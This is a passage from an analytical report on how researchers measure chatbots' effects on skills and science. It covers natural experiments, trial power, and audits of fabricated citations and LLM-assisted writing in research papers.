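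Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that they could not easily recognise as faulty. They cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. But they admit that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction. As placebo tests, they repeated the analysis for a date a week earlier and for the same pre-Easter week in 2022, when there was no block, and did not find the same pattern.

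*Beyond Code* covers 16 weeks instead of eight days and compares Italy with France and Portugal. Trends in the three countries had been similar in the eight weeks before the block. During the block, Italians' productivity fell by 6.4%. The number of programming languages they used for the first time fell by 8.4%, though that result was significant only at the 10% level. Reviews, bug reports and discussions did not change significantly during the block, but rose to 9.6% above their earlier level after it ended.

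The longer window helps, because four days is a short time in a software project, but the result still isn't very firm. When the researchers estimated each week of the block separately, productivity was significantly lower in the first and fourth weeks but not in the second or third. The use of new languages is also a loose measure of learning. A programmer can use a new language with ChatGPT's help and understand little of it, so a fall in new languages during the block would not necessarily show that people were learning less.

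Studies disagree about whether Italians could still use other chatbots during the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that rivals such as Claude and Bard remained accessible, whereas *Beyond Code* gives later European launch dates for both and concludes that programmers had no general-purpose alternative. Many Italians could also get round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in Italian searches for VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and in the use of Tor, a network that does the same, so they treat their estimates as a lower bound.

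The analysts' choices mattered too. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), emphasised a short drop in software releases followed by a quick recovery. The later version puts the gains of novices first. Both studied the same block, but Kreitmeir and Raschky changed the outcomes and groups they looked at. This is a good reason to announce such choices before seeing the data.

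A block also measures slow damage imperfectly, because removing a chatbot does not undo all the effects of introducing it. If Italian programmers produced less in April 2023, the reason could be that ChatGPT was a useful tool or that they had come to depend on it, and the fall in output would look the same either way. Any skills they had lost over months are unlikely to have returned in four weeks.

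### Other blocks, outages and launches

Countries that never had official access to ChatGPT may not provide a reliable longer comparison, because a national ban evidently doesn't guarantee an unexposed population. In the full sample of scientific preprints in *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), estimated ChatGPT use was about 2 percentage points higher in countries without legal access, after adjustment for field and month. A smaller sample showed no significant difference.

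Outages are harder to prepare for, and they affect everyone who relies on the service. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) cites a study that used ChatGPT outages to examine investors' trading. Outages suit that purpose because traders can respond within minutes, but a few hours is far too short to reveal anything about learning or public knowledge.

Companies create another kind of natural experiment when they launch a feature in one country before another. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares the countries over those weeks in late 2023. The tool changed how people wrote their petitions but not how the petitions fared.

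The researchers defined the treatment as access to the tool, whether or not a petitioner used it. This avoids comparing keen users with reluctant ones and is a sensible rule for most of these designs, but including non-users dilutes the estimated effect. Australians could also write petitions with ChatGPT in another browser tab, so the result concerns one built-in tool, not AI writing in general.

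### Randomised trials with a delayed test

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets a chatbot. On average the groups then start out alike in ability, motivation and everything else, so a later difference is either an effect of the assignment or chance. But the groups also have to stay comparable during the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways this can fail: people in the control group use a chatbot on their own, participants pass on what they have learned, the company updates the model halfway through, or one group follows its instructions better than the other.

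The timing of the test matters as much as assigning chatbot access by lottery. While participants still have the chatbot, a test measures what they can do with its help. To find out whether the chatbot has displaced people's own effort, researchers have to test them without it, preferably after enough time for short-lived gains and losses to fade.

Few trials follow participants for long. Of the trials discussed here, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), which tested a chatbot for patients, has the longest follow-up. Patients given access to the chatbot were still having more diagnostic tests three to six months after the trial ended, although their link to it had expired after the original visit. The researchers could not tell whether one exposure had changed what patients asked their doctors for, or whether patients had gone on to consult other AI tools. The trial measured medical care rather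 than knowledge, but it shows that a brief exposure can have an effect months later.

Most of the trials described in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) were much shorter. The review mentions trials of three and four weeks and a 12-week study that it classes as a trial, and gives the usual length as "typically weeks". All of these studies concerned social or emotional outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence, not what people knew. The review adds that participants may behave differently because they know researchers are logging their conversations, and that a demanding schedule over many weeks makes people drop out.

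Dropouts can undo the benefit of random assignment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) started with 183 people and lost 28 of them, or 15%, in 21 days. Four weeks later, fewer than three-quarters of the original participants answered a follow-up survey. These are respectable figures for online research, and the losses in the two groups were similar, but people may have left each group for different reasons. If they left the chatbot group because the chatbot was doing them no good, and the control group because they were bored, those who remained would no longer be comparable. The problem would be far larger in a study lasting several years.

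### How many people a trial needs

A trial also has to be big enough. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For a trial with two equal arms, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

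*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations (SD), 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

| Effect (SD) | People needed per arm |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.02 | 39,250 |

An effect of 0.02 SD is too small for any teacher to notice in a pupil. But if losses of that size accumulated every year, they would reach 0.2 SD after ten years, which would matter across a whole population. A trial would need about 39,000 people per arm to detect a single year's loss.

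A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence of safety. With 400 people per arm, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.14 SD, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with several years of such losses.

The formula also underestimates the sample a trial needs in practice. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims about AI, which raises the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.02 SD to about 67,000 per arm. If half of the control group secretly uses chatbots as much as the treated group does, the difference between the groups halves to 0.01 SD, and the trial needs about 157,000 per arm at the usual 5% level. Assigning whole classes instead of single pupils limits the spread of chatbot use between the groups, but it also requires more pupils, because pupils in the same class resemble each other and each one adds less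 information.

Researchers who use published results to plan a trial may recruit too few people. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that when social and behavioural scientists repeat a study with new data, the effect is typically less than half the original size. To detect an effect that small, a team that relied on the original figure would need at least four times as many people as it had planned for.

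*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) illustrates both the fading of effects and the trouble with small samples. A month after one session with a chatbot, people were less distressed than a control group by 0.26 SD, a smaller difference than at seven days. By the formula, a trial would need about 232 people per arm to detect a difference of 0.26 SD reliably, but only 173 people in total answered the one-month survey. The result was still statistically significant, but small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, because a smaller estimate would not have passed the threshold.

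Large datasets of school records or web pages make it easy to get enough statistical power, but they don't reduce bias. If chatbot adopters would have fallen behind by 0.05 SD anyway, adding a million records will make the estimate more precise but leave it off by 0.05 SD.

### Surveys that follow the same people

Researchers who cannot assign people to use chatbots can survey or test the same people repeatedly and check whether those who start using chatbots change more than the others. This removes the effect of stable differences between people, because someone who has always been poor at mathematics is compared with their own earlier results. The researchers still have to assume that nothing else affecting those results changed along with chatbot use. A student who starts using a chatbot because a course has become too hard breaks that assumption, since the difficulty would explain both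 the chatbot use and the worse marks.

People also choose whether to stop using a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) follows users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Of the 439 people who completed the second survey, 108 had stopped using the service. Those who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to continue (odds ratio 1.95). Comparing people who stayed with people who quit would therefore partly reflect differences between heavy and light users that existed before the study began.

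Repeated surveys can run for years at moderate cost, which makes them better suited than most trials to measuring slow change. But like trials, they lose participants, and some respondents to online surveys now use AI to generate their answers.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss a related option, the field study, in which researchers analyse real conversations or ask people to keep a diary of their chatbot use. People behave more naturally than in a trial, and the records can cover many tasks and kinds of user. But outside events also affect these people, so field studies cannot by themselves show that a chatbot caused a change. Most of the conversation records belong to the companies that run the chatbots. Users can donate their chat histories, but those who do may not be typical.

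### Simulated users

In a simulation, an LLM plays a person with a given background and talks to a chatbot over many sessions. Mitchell and colleagues note that this lets researchers study harmful conversations without exposing anyone to them, and explore risks that have not yet appeared in real life. They also list weaknesses that are serious for studying slow damage. Simulated people drift into unrealistic behaviour over longer periods, descriptions of their background can bring out stereotypes, and simulations are unlikely to reveal kinds of harm absent from the model's training data. Current simulations mostly cover only a few sessions.

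Simpler simulations don't need artificial people. A researcher can calculate how the number of errors people accept as true grows at different rates of correction, or create data with a known effect of −3 and check whether a planned analysis recovers it. The second method would reveal the false gain of 2 points in the example of Schools A and B before anyone collected real data. Neither method can show how large the real effect is, because the researcher chooses the rates and the rules.

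### The unexposed are disappearing

Every design with a comparison group needs people or tasks with little exposure to chatbots, and these are getting harder to find. The clearest evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). In early 2025 it ran a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI. It began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The programmers chose their own tasks, and a lottery then decided whether they could use AI on each one.

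By then many programmers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do unaided. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The raw results now suggested a speedup of 18% for returning programmers and 4% for new ones, but both margins of error included zero. METR concluded that the data were unreliable and probably understated the benefit, because the missing tasks were the ones on which programmers expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more programmers to refuse.

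METR was measuring speed, but a study of lost skills would have a similar problem. The people who refuse to give up chatbots for a year may be the ones who depend on them most, and a trial that excludes those people could miss the greatest harm. They could just as well be the people who use chatbots best, and researchers can't tell which from the volunteers who remain.

Chatbots also affect people who never use them. These people read articles written with a chatbot, sit in classes where the teacher used one to prepare, and take advice from friends who asked one. In the earlier example, other schools fell from 70 to 69. If chatbot-written worksheets caused that fall, the full effect on the adopting schools was −4, but difference-in-differences would still give −3 because it measures only the additional harm to adopters. If chatbots damaged everyone's knowledge equally, the estimate would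 be zero.

This affects studies of public knowledge more than studies of personal skills. Researchers can compare whole towns or countries instead of individuals, so that most indirect effects fall inside the exposed group. But there are fewer towns than people, and articles and web pages cross borders. Only a comparison with the past can capture an effect that has reached everyone, but it is also the comparison that other causes are most likely to distort.

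### Changing models and delayed harm

In a study that lasts several years, the model used at the start will be replaced before the end. Researchers can use one version for the whole trial, as *Principles and Guidelines* suggests, and know exactly what they tested, but few people may still use that version by the time they publish. If they let participants use whatever is current, the study resembles real life more closely, but the result is an average over several products. If error uptake fell and displaced effort rose as the models improved, the average would hide both changes.

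Waiting makes a growing harm easier to detect. If a loss builds up by 0.02 SD a year, a ten-year trial would need only about 393 people per arm, compared with 39,000 for a one-year trial. But it would have to keep several hundred people away from chatbots for a decade, and METR struggled to get programmers to do without AI for single tasks.

A more practical trial would randomise when people start. One group of schools could get chatbots now and another two years later, and researchers could test both groups for years afterwards, including after everyone had access. This would measure the lasting effect of an earlier start, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of using chatbots for life. The comparison would depend on the later group not using chatbots at home before then.

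## How many fabricated citations have entered the scientific record?

Fabricated citations, which refer to works that do not exist, are easier to count than most errors that chatbots introduce. An expert may need several hours to judge whether a sentence in a paper is true, but a program can look up a cited title in databases that cover most scholarly work. Researchers can calculate a baseline years later by running the same program on papers from before ChatGPT. Careful authors should produce almost no fabricated citations, so even a small rise is noticeable.

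Some auditors measure the increase in references that have no match in databases. Others check suspicious references individually and count only those they can confirm are fabricated. For biomedical journals in 2025, the two methods give rates that differ by a factor of more than 30.

### An estimate from 111 million references

The largest estimate of the excess comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They gathered 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three servers for preprints (manuscripts that authors post before peer review) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They then narrowed the references down in stages:

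1. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly work, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They used an LLM to discard entries that were probably not academic works, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, because software had misread some of them, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
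4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if the search returned a clear match, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

Not all the leftovers are fabricated. Some are real works missing from the databases, and others have garbled titles. But the share of leftovers was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used it as the baseline and attributed the later excess to LLMs. This method gives a rate for a whole collection but does not show which references are fabricated.

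The excess grew fastest from the middle of 2024. By August 2025 it had reached these levels:

| Collection | Main fields | Excess rate | Estimated number that month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues had data only up to August and assumed that the trends continued until December, which gave a total of 146,932 fabricated citations for 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a random tenth of the papers and evidently scaled up the result. Any error in that sample's baseline therefore grows tenfold in the total.

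Zhao and colleagues call the estimate conservative, and in some ways it is. Because they matched only titles, a reference with a real title and invented authors counts as valid. So does an invented work that several papers have already cited. But the estimate also assumes a constant baseline, which might not hold. Papers from 2025 cite works that are a few months old, which databases may not have added yet, while databases have had five years to add the works cited in 2020. This lag could raise the unmatched share in the latest months even without any fabrication. The Google Scholar search should catch many of the newest works, and Zhao and colleagues report that their sensitivity tests gave very similar results.

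They also attribute the excess to LLMs because it was higher in arXiv subfields with more signs of LLM-written text (r = 0.441) and in individual papers with more of those signs. The link between subfields is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fields that took up LLMs fastest may also cite the newest work, but the link between individual papers is harder to explain that way.

### Who cites works that don't exist?

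Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. SSRN had more of the severe cases, with rises of 7.4 and 2.0 points. The typical problem is therefore one or two invented works in an otherwise normal list, which a reviewer can easily overlook.

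Papers with fabricated citations tend to come from less experienced researchers. Their last-named authors, often the senior ones, had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than their counterparts on comparable papers on arXiv, and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of fabricated citations than large teams.

By 2025 these authors' output had largely caught up. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LLMs let inexperienced or sloppy researchers produce inaccurate papers in bulk. That may be true, but early-career researchers usually increase their output faster than established ones, so some of the catching up would probably have happened anyway.

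Fabricated citations also give credit to real people. The names in them were 22% less likely than those in real references to match any existing researcher, but when they did match one, that person had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors cited in real references from the same month and field. Male names were also somewhat more common. Zhao and colleagues found signs of the same preference for prominent authors among the valid references in the affected papers. If LLMs also recommended those references, the effect on who gets read would be narrowing rather than error uptake, and it could be larger than the effect of the fabrications because valid references are far more numerous.

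### Moderators and reviewers

arXiv's moderators reject some submissions, and Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 of the rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, the rate of fabricated citations in these had reached 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, 78.8% of the fabricated citations got through. The moderators were not checking reference lists, so they were presumably rejecting these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany invented references.

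Peer review did not remove many fabricated citations either. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated citations were still there. This figure may be somewhat too high, because real works missing from the databases ought to survive editing, and any still counted as fabricated would raise the estimate.

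Rates of fabricated citations were clearly lower in journals in the top tenth by scientific impact and clearly higher in those in the bottom tenth. In between, rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% and didn't consistently rise or fall with impact, so a reader can't infer much about a reference list from a middling journal's reputation.

### Confirmed cases in biomedical journals

Fortune (2026) reported that Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare at Columbia University, began auditing citations after an AI tool added a fabricated source to his own work. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), the resulting letter to The Lancet, covers about 2.5 million open-access articles in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026.

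In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare the method used by Topaz and colleagues with the one used by Zhao and colleagues. Topaz and colleagues started with references that had a DOI or PubMed number, codes that each identify one publication. They checked whether the code led to the work described in the reference. If it didn't, they searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They then used an LLM to help rule out mismatches caused only by formatting, and checked results by hand.

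Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on an analysis that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose tenfold in about two and a half years, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

These numbers are far below the estimate of 8,140 fabricated citations in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper. In 2025, one paper in 458 had fabricated references, with an average of 1.4 per affected paper. By a rough calculation, about 0.008% of references that year were fabricated, compared with an excess rate of 0.27% in the higher estimate.

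Much of the gap probably comes from references that Topaz and colleagues could not check. Of 125.6 million references, 28.5 million had no usable code. An invented work has no code of its own, so the audit could cover a reference to one only if that reference carried a false code or another publication's code. Many fabricated references probably have no code and were left out.

Estimates also depend on the standard of proof. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only when the evidence pointed to fabrication in that particular case. According to Practical Neurology, their validation estimated what share of the flagged references were really fabricated, but not what share of fabricated references they had missed. An excess estimate includes cases that nobody could confirm individually, but it also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 2022. The confirmed count is best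 read as a minimum, and the excess as an estimate of the total whose accuracy depends on the baseline.

The methods give more consistent results for the trend. Topaz and colleagues also found the sharpest rise in mid-2024. An indexing lag would not easily produce that rise in their data, because they looked for codes that led to the wrong work.

### Computing conferences

Two smaller audits relied more heavily on checking by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They selected references that mentioned those conferences or arXiv, and compared each title with the databases using

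similarity = 1 − *d* / *L*

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and *L* is the length of the longer title. If no title scored at least 0.9, they searched for the work by hand.

Sakai and colleagues confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the last of the conferences, the share was 3.7%. These are minimum figures, because they left out references to most other journals and conferences and gave papers the benefit of the doubt. The average arXiv paper in Zhao and colleagues' data had about 30 references, so an excess rate of 0.39% means roughly 12 fabricated references per 100 papers. The gap between the confirmed count and the excess estimate is much smaller here than in biomedicine, although the papers and units differ.

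In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) screened 113,588 references from papers published since 2021 in their own field, computing education research. They flagged 464 references as suspicious and confirmed that 30 of these, in 14 papers, were fabricated. All 14 papers dated from 2025 or 2026. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers were affected. These numbers are small enough that one careless author can change them substantially. Seven of the 30 fabricated references came from a single paper at another conference.

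Only 13 of the 30 were entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least some of the authors. One gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper on AI code generation, but credited it to three well-known researchers who had not written it. Such a reference would pass a search by title alone. Denny and colleagues looked for mismatched authors, so 17 in 30 may not be typical. But if references like these are common elsewhere, Zhao and colleagues missed a lot of them.

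### False alarms

Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers for suspicious references, but only 295 had a confirmed fabrication. A paper with one flagged reference had a 5% chance of containing a fabrication. The chance rose to 61% with four flagged references and 100% with nine or more, because scanning errors rarely occur many times in one paper. Flags are therefore useful for finding papers with many fabrications but poor at finding the most common kind, which has only one or two.

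Database errors cause some of the false alarms. Denny and colleagues classified 828 references whose listed authors seemed wrong. In 229 of these, the printed paper was correct but the publisher's electronic record contained an error, such as the name Chesñevar split in two.

Badalova and Mayr tested five free checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified by hand that 71 were genuine and 33 had problems.

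| Tool | Problems found (of 33) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

In ordinary papers, where fabrication is much rarer than in this test, false alarms would far outnumber real cases. Suppose 270 of 100,000 references are fabricated, which matches the excess rate for PubMed Central. A tool with the same error rates as RefChecker in this test would find about 262 of them and wrongly flag about 50,600 genuine ones, so only one flag in 194 would be correct. Three documents are too few for a reliable error rate, and the tools may do better on tidy reference lists. But an editor who rejected papers on such flags alone would mostly reject the work of honest authors.

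LLMs used to check references can also mistake genuine recent papers for fabricated ones. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of LLM-based checkers, most models wrongly flagged a far larger share of references to works from 2024–2025 than to works from 2021–2023, probably because the later works appeared after the models' training data ended. Two newer Claude models, trained on later data, did no worse on the recent works. An auditor using an out-of-date model could therefore report an increase in fabricated references when the flagged papers were real.

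### Paper mills and other causes

Topaz and colleagues could not determine what caused the fabrications they found. They name AI tools, deliberate misconduct and paper mills as possible causes. Tay found citations to the nonexistent work credited to Ben Williamson in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

Paper mills could explain part of the rise in fabricated citations in biomedical journals, but they are a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because they mainly sell authorship of journal articles and the rise also occurred on preprint servers and at computing conferences. Mills can also use LLMs. If a mill that used to copy real references now generates false ones with an LLM, both the mill and the LLM are causes, and an estimate of how many fabricated citations would not exist without chatbots should include those references.

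There is also good evidence that honest authors can end up with false references. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three LLMs with web search the titles and main authors of 931 real papers and asked for full reference entries. Only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests that the models relied on their training even when they could have looked the answer up. After the models revised their entries using records from a retrieval program, 78.3% were fully correct.

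In a similar case, *PNAS*, a leading American journal, retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026, as 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* ("Who is to blame?"). The authors said they had given Microsoft Copilot the PubMed numbers of their references, asked it for a formatted list, and not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references in the published list did not appear in public databases. By their account, they started with real sources and the chatbot replaced them with false ones.

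Authors can also copy a false entry from a database without using AI, so Sakai and colleagues argue that a fabricated reference alone does not prove an author used an LLM. But across millions of papers, LLMs are the best explanation for a sharp rise in fabricated references, which two different methods date to mid-2024. How much of the rise is due to paper mills or bad databases remains unknown.

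### Have publishers' checks changed the trend?

Conferences and publishers responded more strictly in 2026. Denny and colleagues report that arXiv proposed long bans for authors who submit fabricated references, and that some computing education venues now reject papers containing them without review. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers and found more than 100 that cited nonexistent works. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals told the news site STAT that the journals already used automated checks and had not found a fabricated reference in any published paper of theirs.

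Other journals have been slower to correct fake references. In November 2025, a paper in a Springer Nature journal cited a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to a co-founder of Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions. A year later the journal had still not updated the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). Journal editors have also published fake references. In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom because the editors who wrote it could not explain its fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

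These cases show that policies differ, but not whether the rate of fabricated citations is falling. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, Topaz and colleagues' in February 2026, and Denny and colleagues' at the start of April 2026. The rate was still rising at the end of all three datasets, and most of the stricter policies are too recent to have affected them.

Better models should also help. In 2023, two researchers found that 55% of the citations in literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Those two models rarely invented citations, although some other recent models still did. But many papers take months or years to appear, so journals will continue to publish manuscripts written with older models. The rate of fake citations may already be falling in new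 manuscripts, even if published papers don't show it yet.

A fall in the published rate would also be hard to interpret. Models could be inventing fewer works, authors could be checking more carefully, or journals could be catching more. The remaining errors could also be ones the tools tend to miss, such as real titles with the wrong authors. Auditing submissions as well as published papers would help separate these explanations. For example, ACL's organisers could report each year how many submissions failed the check and how many problems authors had corrected by the final version.

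### What does a fabricated reference show about a paper?

If a paper cites a work that doesn't exist, its authors didn't check that reference against the source. They may still have read a real source, as the *PNAS* authors may have before Copilot changed their reference list. A reader can't use the fabricated reference to check the claim, and has some reason to check the paper's other references.

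A paper with fabricated references may still reach true conclusions, since a team can run a sound experiment and then use a chatbot to pad the introduction with references. Sakai and colleagues point out that the conference papers they flagged had been accepted for their substantive contributions, and they recommend corrections rather than penalties. Fabricated references tend to be more common in weaker work, judging by the higher rate among manuscripts that arXiv rejected, but a tendency across thousands of manuscripts is a poor basis for judging any one of them.

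The effect of a fabricated citation also depends on what the reference was for. A false entry in a list of background reading may change nothing, but an invented study can alter the result of a systematic review, where the cited studies are the evidence. Denny and colleagues cite an argument by David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini that fabricated citations may amount to research misconduct when they serve as data in this way. Reviews also spread errors further. Tay, writing for the library of Singapore Management University, warns that later authors may repeatedly summarise and cite one unreliable paper until its claims look like a consensus.

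The audits do not show how often any of this happens. To find out, researchers could match papers that have fabricated references with similar papers that have none, and ask experts to check the methods and conclusions of both without knowing which are which. If the papers with fabricated references had more errors elsewhere, such references would be a useful warning sign. If not, most of the damage would be to the reference lists.

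Even when a paper's references are complete and accurate, its authors may have read none of the cited works or cited them for claims they do not support. Spinellis argues in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* that an impressive bibliography is no longer credible evidence of effort or understanding, now that producing one takes almost no work.

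## Can less visible damage to science be measured?

A database search can expose an invented reference, but not a real reference attached to the wrong claim or a mistake in a proof. Finding those requires reading the paper and often its sources. Researchers have begun to use LLMs for this reading, which makes large studies practical but adds the LLMs' mistakes to the results. They have also estimated how many papers are written with an LLM's help, which shows how widely any damage could spread.

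### How many papers show signs of LLM writing?

Programs that look for AI text in a single paper are often wrong. It is easier to estimate the share of LLM-assisted papers in a large collection, because LLMs use some ordinary words, such as "potential" and "these", more often than human authors do. Let *a* be the share of papers written with an LLM's help and *q* the share of all papers that contain a given word. Then:

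*q* = (1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *m*

Here *h* is the share of purely human papers that contain the word, and *m* is the share of LLM-assisted papers that do. Solving for *a* gives:

*a* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found the word "these" in 50% of abstracts from December 2025 in PubMed Central. Extending the trend from 2018 to 2022 gave 33%, which they used for *h*. Nobody can observe *m* directly, and the answer depends heavily on it:

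| Assumed value of *m* | Estimated share of LLM-assisted abstracts (*a*) |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 63% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 100% | 25% |

The last row is a minimum, since *m* can't exceed 100%.

Researchers can estimate *m* by asking an LLM to write or rewrite abstracts and counting the words. Liang and colleagues applied this approach to 1.12 million papers dated January 2020 to September 2024, in a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). LLM use rose steadily, fastest in computer science and more slowly in mathematics and the *Nature* journals. But the estimate depends on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues report that one team estimated LLM use in computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 18%, and another at 35%.

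Their own method avoids the problem by counting papers that contain at least one word from a long list. Almost every LLM-assisted paper should contain one, so *m* is close to 100% and the minimum is a good estimate of the true share. In simulated collections, the method came within 2 percentage points of that share. They applied it to 1.19 million biomedical papers and estimated that 19% were LLM-assisted in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. For December 2025 alone, the estimate was 89%.

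The 89% covers any paper with signs of an LLM somewhere in its main text, including light editing. The estimate was 68% for random 255-word passages from Discussion sections and 32% for those from Methods sections. The 89% is also less certain than the simulations suggest, because *h* comes from a trend that ended in 2022. Since then, human authors may have picked up the favoured words from LLMs or learned to avoid them. Estimates also depend on the method used. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) gives two estimates for the same engineering abstracts from 2025, 26.9% and 18.8%.

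### Why exposure is not harm

These figures don't show that the papers are worse. In 2025 the estimated share was 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for papers from Britain, which suggests that many authors use LLMs to improve their English. A Korean biologist who does so may publish the same findings more clearly. And a paper written entirely by a person can still contain an analysis that an AI agent got wrong.

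Estimates of exposure are more useful for comparing groups. If LLMs cause a kind of error, it should be more common where authors use them more, as Zhao and colleagues found for fabricated references. Such comparisons will get harder as use becomes nearly universal, because if 89% of papers are LLM-assisted, the other 11% probably come from unusual authors.

### Real sources, unsupported claims

Unsupported citations, which cite a real work for something it does not say, were common before chatbots. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that manual audits found misquoted sources in 10% to 25% of citations, depending on the field, and that one study judged 39% of a biomedical sample inaccurate. An increase of a few percentage points is hard to detect against a baseline that high.

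BibAgent is a program that uses an LLM to compare a citing sentence with its source. To test it, its developers chose one recent paper from each of 254 fields and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 25 false citations of each paper. Some applied a finding to the wrong population, and others presented a correlation as a cause. With the full text of the source, BibAgent running on GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 98.8% of the errors, compared with 92.1% for GPT-5 alone.

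Many sources are behind paywalls. On an easier set of errors, without access to the sources' text, GPT-5 with web search scored 36.2% and BibAgent scored 80.3%. BibAgent collects open papers that cite the same source and checks whether they describe it in the same way. If most of those papers repeat the same misreading, BibAgent will tend to accept it.

The scores also overstate BibAgent's performance, because a diagnosis counted as a success if any one of three attempts was right. All 6,350 test items were false citations, so the scores don't show how often BibAgent would flag a correct one. An LLM wrote the errors, and real authors' errors may be harder to recognise.

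*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tests citations that AI agents produced while working on biomedical questions. Only about 35 of 4,863 were fabricated, but 15.9% of the 4,649 real ones it assessed did not support the claim they were cited for. Checking only whether the sources exist would have missed these roughly 740 citations. However, the citations came straight from the agents, and a careful author might have corrected them before publication.

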